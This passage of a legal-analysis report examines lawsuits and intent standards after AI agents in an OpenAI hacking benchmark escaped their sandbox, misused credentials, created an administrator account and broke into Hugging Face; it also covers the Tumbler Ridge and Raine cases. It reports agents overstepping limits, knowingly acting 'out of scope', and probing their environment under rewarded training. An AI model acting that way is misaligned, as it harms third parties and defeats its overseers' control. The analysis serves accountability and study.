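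The first lawsuit over the break-in relies on this section. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data without permission and introducing a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The supporting facts include OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' safeguards and to give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

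Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the argument that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents it "knew were running amok". But knowing that agents are misbehaving is different from knowing that they are inside someone else's computer. A manager who knew only that the agents had taken over an internal service and might get out again was aware of a risk, which makes her reckless. Section 502 requires her to have known that the agents were accessing a computer without permission, or at least that they were practically certain to.

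She probably wouldn't need to have had Hugging Face in mind, since the section applies to "any" computer. OpenAI's agents had used outsiders' accounts and systems since May, so LASST's case would be much stronger if someone at OpenAI knew about those earlier intrusions before the company restarted the tests on 7 July.

Wilful blindness could also help LASST, because the agents' internet access was an existing fact from 8 July. An engineer who was nearly sure the agents had this access, and who avoided checking the records that would have confirmed it, might count as having known. An engineer who merely trusted the new safeguards too much would not.

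### Could the agents' own knowledge count?

LASST's complaint also hints at a shorter route to proving intent. Bot Mutiny quotes one agent describing the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and others recognising that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If human employees had written those messages, OpenAI would face a serious risk of criminal liability. A company can be guilty of a federal crime because of what one employee did and knew, provided that she was acting within her job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

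This rule transfers a person's guilt to a company, but an AI agent can't have a guilty mind in law, so it has no guilt to transfer, however damning its messages look. The *Model Penal Code* holds people responsible for crimes they commit through someone innocent, such as a thief who sends a small child to fetch a stranger's bag. But the thief must have the mental state for theft himself, so a similar rule for AI agents would still depend on the mental state of OpenAI's staff.

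The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related problem in a contract dispute, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Two programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The result depended partly on whether one side knew that the other was making a mistake, but no human had been watching. The court looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had no such knowledge and let the trades stand.

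A court that applied that approach to OpenAI would again focus on the developers. But the judges stressed that the programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning they always responded to the same inputs in the same way. A plan that an agent devises itself is much further removed from what its developer had in mind. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system, rather than a person, causes an intrusion.

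### "The AI did it" is no longer a defence

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on the section to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents, noting that the company both developed and deployed them.

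Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but the person suing must still prove his case. Suppose the stranger whose files the shopkeeper's agent deleted sues her for negligence. She can't escape liability by saying that the agent picked the folder by itself. If he sues instead under a law against knowingly deleting other people's data, he has to prove that she knew. She can still reply that she had no idea whose files they were, because that denies part of his case.

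OpenAI is in the same position under section 502. It can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing, but not that it should escape liability because the agents acted on their own. Much the same evidence would support both arguments, including evidence that the agents escaped through a previously unknown weakness. Section 1714.46 lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a judge may have to let a jury hear how independently the agents behaved while telling jurors not to treat that independence as an excuse.

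LASST may also have to show that the section covers its own case, because the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. The section is in the Civil Code and applies to lawsuits, not criminal charges. It will probably matter most in negligence claims, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove knowledge and defendants might otherwise use the AI's independence as an excuse.

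### Claims that may need no intent

Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly under section 502, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state-of-mind requirement depends on which of the three is alleged.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and the plaintiff then has to prove whatever that law requires. LASST's claim that OpenAI broke section 502 therefore still needs proof of knowledge, although on the balance of probabilities rather than beyond reasonable doubt. Its claim that OpenAI acted unfairly doesn't need that proof, because a court can find a practice unfair because of its effects, regardless of what the company knew or intended. Lotz reports that LASST accuses the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which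 means leaving other people to bear the harm from the risks it takes.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST is seeking a court order but no damages. The order would forbid OpenAI, among other things, from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. If OpenAI's account is right, that part of the order wouldn't have covered the July break-in, because nobody knew it was happening. The ban on unfair practices that LASST also requests would do more to make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

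The group may have trouble showing that it can sue at all, because a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that an AI safety group explains AI incidents anyway. Hugging Face would not have this problem. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said that LASST had gone ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action.

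California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. He does not need to show that the state lost anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, explains that the unfair competition claim concerns misleading statements about testing. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI knew its assurances were false.

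The public nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. In California, a public nuisance is roughly a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares, such as clean air or passable roads. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta considers OpenAI a nuisance because its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The state can point to many possible victims. According to Stanciuc, it alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

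Nuisance doesn't require a wish to cause harm, and courts have often accepted negligence or an unusually dangerous activity as enough. But in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court looked for proof that companies promoting lead paint for use inside homes had actually known of the hazard. OpenAI could argue for the same requirement. The state would probably find this easier to meet than section 502's requirement, because it would have to prove only that OpenAI knew its testing was dangerous, and OpenAI has published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. OpenAI's stronger objection seems to be that testing software in private interferes with no public right.

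Bonta's complaint nevertheless accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. One reason may be that the state is seeking fines of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and the court must consider how wilful the misconduct was when it sets the amount. The number of violations could affect the total even more. If each of the 80 or so losses of control counted once, the maximum would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a million users had each received a misleading assurance and the court counted every one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it complains about.

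### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit" but did not publicly explain which part of the legal argument it rejects. In response to California, its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that most cases of misbehaviour by its models had been minor, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Boone adds that Pusateri listed steps the company had taken since July, such as publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

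Those later steps are no defence to a claim about what OpenAI did in July. They could still affect the outcome, because both plaintiffs want orders controlling its future conduct, and a court is less likely to grant one if the danger has passed. LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless a court intervenes.

OpenAI's complaint that the state singled it out for an industry-wide problem is weaker than it sounds, because a common practice can be evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. Judge Hand, who later wrote the formula for negligence, settled this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The problem's prevalence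 may even hurt OpenAI, since it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major laboratory has found it.

As of 17 November, Bot Mutiny had found no report of a ruling in the state's case or of a formal court response by OpenAI. News coverage of LASST's suit doesn't mention a ruling either. Whether section 502 can apply to a company whose agents acted without instructions therefore remains open.

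### Negligence

An ordinary negligence claim would require the least proof about OpenAI's thinking, but neither suit is one. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and harmed it as a result. In Hand's terms, the burden of precautions would include delaying the tests after 5 July until OpenAI had a better sandbox. The probability of harm would be the chance that agents that had already escaped once would escape again.

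Section 1714.46 would help Hugging Face, since OpenAI couldn't blame the agents, but the type of loss might be a bigger obstacle to its claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income lost because of a gas leak that hadn't injured them or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's costs for investigating and rebuilding its systems are also purely financial. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had interfered directly with its servers, which sounds much more like property damage.

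### Britain and the European Union

British law has the same gap as American hacking law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who uses a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, and who knows that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks OpenAI probably lacked this intent. The firm suggests that Parliament may need to decide whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm online should be an offence.

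Recklessness can be enough under section 3 of the Act, which covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or hinder access to its data. The person need only be reckless about that result, but must know that the act is unauthorised. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA similarly applies recklessness to the harm and a more demanding test to the intrusion. A British prosecutor would therefore face much the same difficulty with OpenAI, and would also have to connect events in America to Britain.

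The EU's AI Act applies to companies rather than intruders and sets a much lower threshold for state of mind. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules, so the Commission does not have to prove that the company intended or knew about an intrusion. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can also fine a provider that negligently gives it incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

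The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted a similar test in data protection law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), it held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if its management didn't know about the conduct. If the court reads Article 101 the same way, OpenAI couldn't escape a fine by showing that warnings never reached its leaders.

The Act also generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the agents. But the duty to assess serious risks includes risks from a model's development, and OpenAI released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. Article 101 took effect on 2 August 2026, after the break-in, so the Commission would have a stronger case for fining OpenAI over failures that continued or began after that date.

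| Law | Mental state required | What the claimant, prosecutor or regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Intent as to the access | Someone at OpenAI intended unauthorised access, which produced information |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intent as to the access, recklessness as to the damage | Someone intended the access and ignored a known risk of damage |
| California Penal Code, section 502 | Knowledge | Someone knew that the agents were accessing a computer without permission, or were practically certain to |
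| Unfair Competition Law, unlawful practice | Whatever the other law requires | OpenAI broke another law, such as section 502 |
| Unfair Competition Law, unfair or fraudulent practice | None | OpenAI's practices were unfair, or its statements were likely to deceive |
| Public nuisance in California | No intent to harm, but possibly knowledge of the hazard | OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interfered with a public right |
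| Negligence | None | OpenAI took less than reasonable care and so caused a type of harm the law compensates |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent as to the access, knowledge that it is unauthorised | Someone meant to gain access and knew that she had no permission |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, intent or recklessness as to the harm | Someone knew that the act was unauthorised and at least ignored a known risk of harm |
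| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | OpenAI broke a rule that applied to the model and should at least have known better |

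## Which facts show that a company was reckless or acted deliberately?

Most of the laws that might apply to OpenAI depend on what someone there knew or intended. Because people who ignore a danger rarely say so, lawyers usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a court can infer what a person was thinking. If the shopkeeper had opened the stranger's folder an hour before her agent deleted it, a jury could infer that she knew it was there.

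Under California's standard jury instructions, circumstantial evidence can prove a case as well as direct evidence such as a confession. In a criminal case, if the evidence about a defendant's mental state supports two reasonable conclusions and one of them is innocent, the jury must choose the innocent one. A civil jury can choose whichever is more likely. A company with a reasonable innocent explanation for its behaviour can therefore avoid conviction but still lose a lawsuit.

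### Earlier warnings

Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person noticed the risk, and a warning can show that they did. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and fixes would have cost a few dollars a car. The plaintiffs also had evidence that the results reached senior managers, who went ahead with the car anyway. Without that evidence, the tests might have shown only that Ford's engineers knew of the danger.

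A warning is stronger evidence if it closely matches the harm that followed. OpenAI has said for years that AI could make cyberattacks easier, but such a general statement is weak evidence that it expected its own agents to attack a particular kind of target in a particular week. An engineer's written warning that the agents could get out through the package service would be much stronger.

The usual innocent explanation for not acting on a warning is that large organisations receive many warnings, and most come to nothing. After an accident, investigators look for the one that came true, and it seems much clearer than it did at the time. To weigh a warning fairly, a court would need to know how many similar ones the same people had received and what they normally did about them.

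### Safeguards off and rules broken

Disabling a safeguard is deliberate, but the reason may be good. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, repeats a common comparison to an engineer who removes a car's brakes for a crash test and doesn't commit a crime when the car crashes. Tests of dangerous abilities are similar. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark that OpenAI was running in July. Its main experiments were also run with the filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models turned off, because otherwise they would have measured the filters instead of the models' abilities.

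The comparison with a test track works only if the track has walls. A company that removes one safeguard needs another that is strong enough to replace it, and in July OpenAI relied on the sandbox. The decision to disable the filters is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's state of mind by itself, and what its staff believed about the sandbox matters much more.

Even a fatal accident may not lead to charges against the company. Voss recalls that one of Uber's driverless test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and that investigators found Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. Uber told them it did this to stop the car from behaving erratically under computer control. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

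A breach of the company's own policy is slightly stronger evidence, because someone at the company must have recognised a danger to write the policy. California accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court let a jury consider a police department's own driving rules as evidence of what proper care required, though breaking them did not automatically make the department negligent.

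There are good reasons for that restraint. A company with strict rules will break them more often than a company with hardly any, and courts shouldn't reward the second for its low standards. The employee who broke the rule may also never have read it. A breach is better evidence of recklessness if a manager who understood the reason for the rule approved a request for an exception.

### Carrying on after notice

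The evidence is usually stronger when a company continues after something has gone wrong. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent deletes a stranger's file on Monday and she runs it again on Tuesday with the same settings. She can no longer say that the danger never occurred to her. But if a technician told her on Monday evening that he had fixed the problem, she may have been only careless, or not even careless.

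The steps a company took in between can therefore decide the case. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (2018), a California appeal court rejected a claim for punitive damages over a wildfire that started when a tree touched a power line. The plaintiffs argued that the company had failed to check how its contractors trained their tree inspectors. The court accepted that the company's efforts to prevent fires might have been inadequate, but found them inconsistent with conscious disregard of the danger. An AI company that seriously tried but failed to repair its sandbox could make the same argument.

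### Motive and concealment

California alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Even if true, this does little to distinguish recklessness from negligence, because careless companies want to grow as much as reckless ones do. Motive is useful when it explains a particular decision. If a manager wrote that the July tests had to restart by a certain day because a product launch depended on them, the message would suggest she had considered the risk and decided the launch was worth it. But she might only have been in a hurry and believed the repairs had worked.

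Concealment can be much stronger evidence, especially if it begins before the harm. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution only then. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for that. Hiding something afterwards is more ambiguous. It shows what people knew when they hid it, which may be more than they knew when they acted. An innocent company may also be secretive because it is embarrassed, fears lawsuits or wants to protect its customers' privacy.

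California accuses OpenAI of withholding information and obstructing its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports a similar complaint from British Columbia's attorney general about a user who carried out a mass shooting. The alleged withholding came after the events, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed beforehand. A court may sometimes draw conclusions from missing evidence, but that is a separate question. OpenAI can also point out that it disclosed its agents' role in the break-in within a day or so of discovering it.

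### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

All this evidence concerns people, so a court also has to decide when a person's knowledge counts as the company's. In civil law, an employee's knowledge generally counts if it matters to her job, even if she never passes it on. If a security engineer reads an alert and forgets to mention it, the company is still treated as having been warned. The rule doesn't apply to an employee who acts entirely against the company's interests, such as one who is stealing from it.

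The rule is harder to apply when several employees each know part of the truth. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but it failed to report 31 of this customer's. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. Under that instruction, if one employee knew about the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew about both.

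The First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the bank's conviction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees as they divide work, and should not escape responsibility by doing so. This became known as the collective-knowledge doctrine.

Critics object that adding up what different employees know can make a company guilty when none of its employees is. Hagemann and Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that lawyers had misread *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which they said was about a company that deliberately avoided learning the facts. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that the government could not combine different employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The judges thought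 this would punish companies for something closer to negligence.

The dispute matters for OpenAI because, by its own account, different people saw the signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. If a court combined what these people knew, it would find that OpenAI knew before it restarted the tests that its agents could cooperate, reach the internet and seize control of internal systems.

Even then, the doctrine can't supply a fact that nobody knew, which favours OpenAI because, as far as anyone has shown, no employee knew until 20 July that agents were inside Hugging Face. Recklessness also requires someone to realise that the known facts together amount to a serious risk. If the reports never reached anyone who could make that connection, the more natural criticism is that OpenAI had a bad system for passing on warnings. That is usually negligence, unless a manager knew how bad the system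 was and didn't fix it.

In California, whether a company owes punitive damages depends on what its officers, directors or managing agents did or knew. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. A job title isn't enough, nor is the power to hire and fire. The manager in that case qualified because she ran eight shops with at least 65 employees and made most of the important decisions about the shops.

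Under this test, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June probably weren't managing agents. The person who approved the restart on 7 July might have been one, particularly if they could set the rules for testing dangerous models. OpenAI might therefore have known enough to owe compensation but not punitive damages, which would require a sufficiently senior person to have known enough.

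### Is an unread alert knowledge?

AI companies monitor so much activity that their software raises many alerts nobody reads. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), in which a former employee testified that he didn't remember reading information Intel had sent him about his pension investments. The justices unanimously held that he did not have "actual knowledge" of what he hadn't read. They added that a court could infer actual knowledge from other evidence, such as a record showing that he had opened the document, and that wilful blindness might also count.

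The case concerned a deadline for pension claims, so it doesn't bind a court that is judging an AI company, but the same approach seems right. An alert that sits in a queue proves that the company could have learned of a danger, which is often enough for negligence. If every stored alert counted as knowledge, a company that kept detailed logs would be treated as knowing almost everything its systems did, and a competitor that kept none would be better off.

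A company shouldn't be able to avoid knowledge just by leaving the reading to machines, though. Suppose a monitoring tool produces 500 serious alerts a day and the security team has time for 50. A manager who knows this and neither hires more staff nor improves the tool knows that some real emergencies will go unread. She may be reckless about that risk even though she knows nothing about any particular alert. If she had one kind of alert sent to an inbox nobody reads because she was nearly sure what those alerts would show, a court could find her wilfully blind.

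OpenAI can't use this defence for 27 June, because its responders read the alert and investigated it. It could use the defence for any records of what agents did in training in May that nobody examined until after the break-in.

### Tumbler Ridge: when employees read the warning

In another set of lawsuits against OpenAI, the parties largely agree that employees saw the danger signs, but disagree about how the company decided not to tell the police. According to the Canadian authorities, on 10 February 2026 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed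 the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

The victims' lawyers claim that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, considered them a credible threat to real people, and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Courthouse News describes claims that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm, but that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province made a similar accusation when it sued on 21 September.

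Thirty new lawsuits filed on 2 September added an alleged motive. The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman approved the decision. They make the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but don't yet have direct proof.

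OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations concerns played no role. OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in March. Altman later apologised to the town because the company had not alerted them. The company's stated policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

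The dispute over Lehane matters because the same refusal could reflect two different states of mind. A manager who honestly concluded that the threat fell short of the company's threshold made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, while one who agreed with the investigators but worried about publicity consciously ignored the risk. Edelson PC, the law firm representing the victims, mentions a more sympathetic concern in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person. Minutes or messages showing that managers discussed this concern in June 2025 would help OpenAI, but if nobody mentioned it until after the shooting, it would look more like an excuse.

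The employees' recommendation is still strong evidence. It makes it hard for OpenAI to say that nobody could have guessed what the user might do. OpenAI gave that response to a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But the recommendation only proves awareness of a risk, not certainty that an attack would follow. The victims also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which would normally require actual knowledge of the planned crime. The user's second account makes that knowledge harder to prove, because OpenAI says it did not know the user had come back.

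California courts may not reach these questions. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers say any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

### Raine v. OpenAI: from recklessness to intent

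Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about harming himself. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that it had rushed its GPT-4o model to market without adequate testing. They amended their complaint on 22 October, moving their legal theory from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct", according to the *News Alert* (2025) announcing the change.

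The new evidence came from OpenAI's policy documents. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* says OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with instructions to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations" instead. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) identifies the document changed in February as the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

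The family also alleges that OpenAI's motive was to keep users talking because it was competing with Google and others, and that its executives knew the product's emotional pull would endanger vulnerable users. The complaint says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, after the February change. That increase may help the family show that the change caused harm, but not what OpenAI expected in February, because the increase came later.

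These documents are good evidence that OpenAI changed its rules on purpose. But as in the case of Dr Geiger's patient, a deliberate decision doesn't prove that the injury was intended. The alleged motive doesn't require OpenAI to have wanted a user to die, and a user's death is bad for a company that wants more engagement. The evidence fits recklessness better than intent to injure. TIME (2025) reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's risks and disregarded them, which is close to the usual definition of recklessness.

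The changes may also have an innocent explanation. Someone in distress who receives a flat refusal may feel rejected and stop asking for help, so a more supportive conversation could be the safer design. The revised instructions still told the model not to encourage self-harm and to try to prevent imminent harm, a combination the family calls contradictory. Drafts and internal comments from the people who wrote the rules could show whether they had sought clinical advice or were mainly trying to keep users online. OpenAI declined to discuss the details of the case but said it continuously refines its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

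The family's formal claims don't depend on intent. The amended complaint still alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, along with a claim on behalf of Adam's estate. The accusation of intentional misconduct could matter most for the amount of damages, since California allows punitive damages on an estate's claim. It might also influence how a jury sees the rest of the case.

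The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" Adam's decline. According to Edelson PC, the automated flags in his case led to no meaningful intervention. If no human saw those flags, they may show that OpenAI had the means to notice his condition, but not that anyone did. In Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, employees allegedly read the conversations.

No jury has heard the case. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined it with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen such lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 4 August, MLex reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (*San Francisco judge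 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

### What did OpenAI know before the Hugging Face break-in?

According to Voss, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His opinion deserves some weight because his company was the victim, but he couldn't directly know what OpenAI's staff intended, and a company can be reckless without malice.

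Some critics think OpenAI had predicted the attack. Wang and colleagues published the ExploitGym paper in May 2026, and two of its authors worked at OpenAI. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret code, or flag, protected by the program's defences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model captured 210 flags, but it obtained 90 of them (43%) without using the intended flaw.

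Voss goes too far in taking this as proof that "OpenAI themselves said it could happen". The agents in the paper had usually found a nearby flaw in the software they were supposed to attack. Sometimes they decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for new ones in the same target. The researchers counted this as an impressive ability, and they did not report agents breaking into anyone else's computers. Finding a different flaw in the assigned target does not show that an agent will attack other targets.

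The paper did contain two other warnings. It said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later named impossible tasks as one cause of the break-in. It also reported that when GPT-5.5 was tested with OpenAI's normal filters on, they stopped every attempt. OpenAI therefore had reason to know that a strong model might abandon its assigned route, and that without the filters little but the sandbox would restrain it. However, the two OpenAI authors may have had a limited role, because the academic authors designed the benchmark while the companies' staff gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments.

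Events on OpenAI's own network were a much better warning than the paper. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break into the package service to reach the internet. On 13 May, another agent used a stranger's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file. These incidents closely resemble the July attack on a small scale. But OpenAI's report draws on its later investigation and doesn't establish that anyone had noticed these two incidents at the time.

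One of the report's most troubling findings is that, during one training run for the research model, the agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and OpenAI's scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI found this pattern in August, when it searched old records after the break-in, so the discovery can't show what anyone believed in July. It would be strong evidence of recklessness if someone had found the pattern in June and said nothing.

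The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's responders had worked out that the agents were using the package service to move around the network, which was not part of the test. The monitoring tool had also detected agents scanning the network for ways into other machines. The on-call staff might have had an innocent reason to dismiss the scanning, since ExploitGym is a hacking test and they might have expected traffic that looked like hacking and assumed that the test was working.

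By 7 July, OpenAI knew much more. Its responders had found an unauthorised administrator account and software that could run commands on the package service. They had blocked the vulnerable routes, restricted what agents could ask the service to do, and stopped giving new runs the shared password that earlier agents had misused. On 6 July the company reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the package software. These actions show that the responders took the problem seriously, but they had less than two days to consider whether their repairs were enough.

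A worked example shows how these facts might add up. Suppose a juror thinks at the start that OpenAI was probably negligent and puts the odds that it was reckless instead at 1 to 4. All the percentages here are invented. If 95% of reckless companies and 90% of merely negligent ones would reduce the safeguards for such a test, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. If 60% of reckless companies would resume testing within two days of a known compromise, and 20% of negligent ones would, the ratio for that fact is 3. The new odds are

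1/4 × 1.06 × 3 ≈ 0.8, which is about 4 to 5, or a probability of 44%.

Almost all of the change in the juror's view comes from the restart. The ExploitGym paper would add little, because a company running that test would probably have read the paper whether it was reckless or negligent. The juror now has serious doubts about OpenAI but still thinks negligence is a little more likely.

One internal document could change the probability of recklessness substantially in either direction. An engineer's written warning to the person who approved the restart that the agents would probably escape again would raise it to about 80%, assuming a likelihood ratio of 5. A test report showing that engineers had attacked the rebuilt service themselves and found no way out would lower it to about 21%, assuming a ratio of 1/3.

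The juror also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If the responders' discovery of the message board never reached their leaders, the decisions to continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July might both have come from the same breakdown in communication, and the second would then add less evidence of recklessness than its ratio suggests. If the same manager had seen all the reports and made both decisions, the second would be much more damaging, because she would already have seen the first one go wrong.

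## When a user misuses an AI system, how is the company's share of fault judged?

Nobody is known to have wanted the break-in at Hugging Face, but in many other AI incidents the user wanted the harm and asked for it. The user's intent doesn't rule out fault by the company that built the system, which may still have been careless or reckless. A court then has to decide whether the company was at fault and, if so, how much of the loss it should bear.

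Suppose the shopkeeper deliberately has her agent delete a rival's folder. Suppose also that the developer knew customers had been using the agent to destroy other people's files, but had dropped a planned confirmation step because it annoyed subscribers. The shopkeeper acted with intent and the developer was reckless, so the rival could sue both.

### Which misuse should a company expect?

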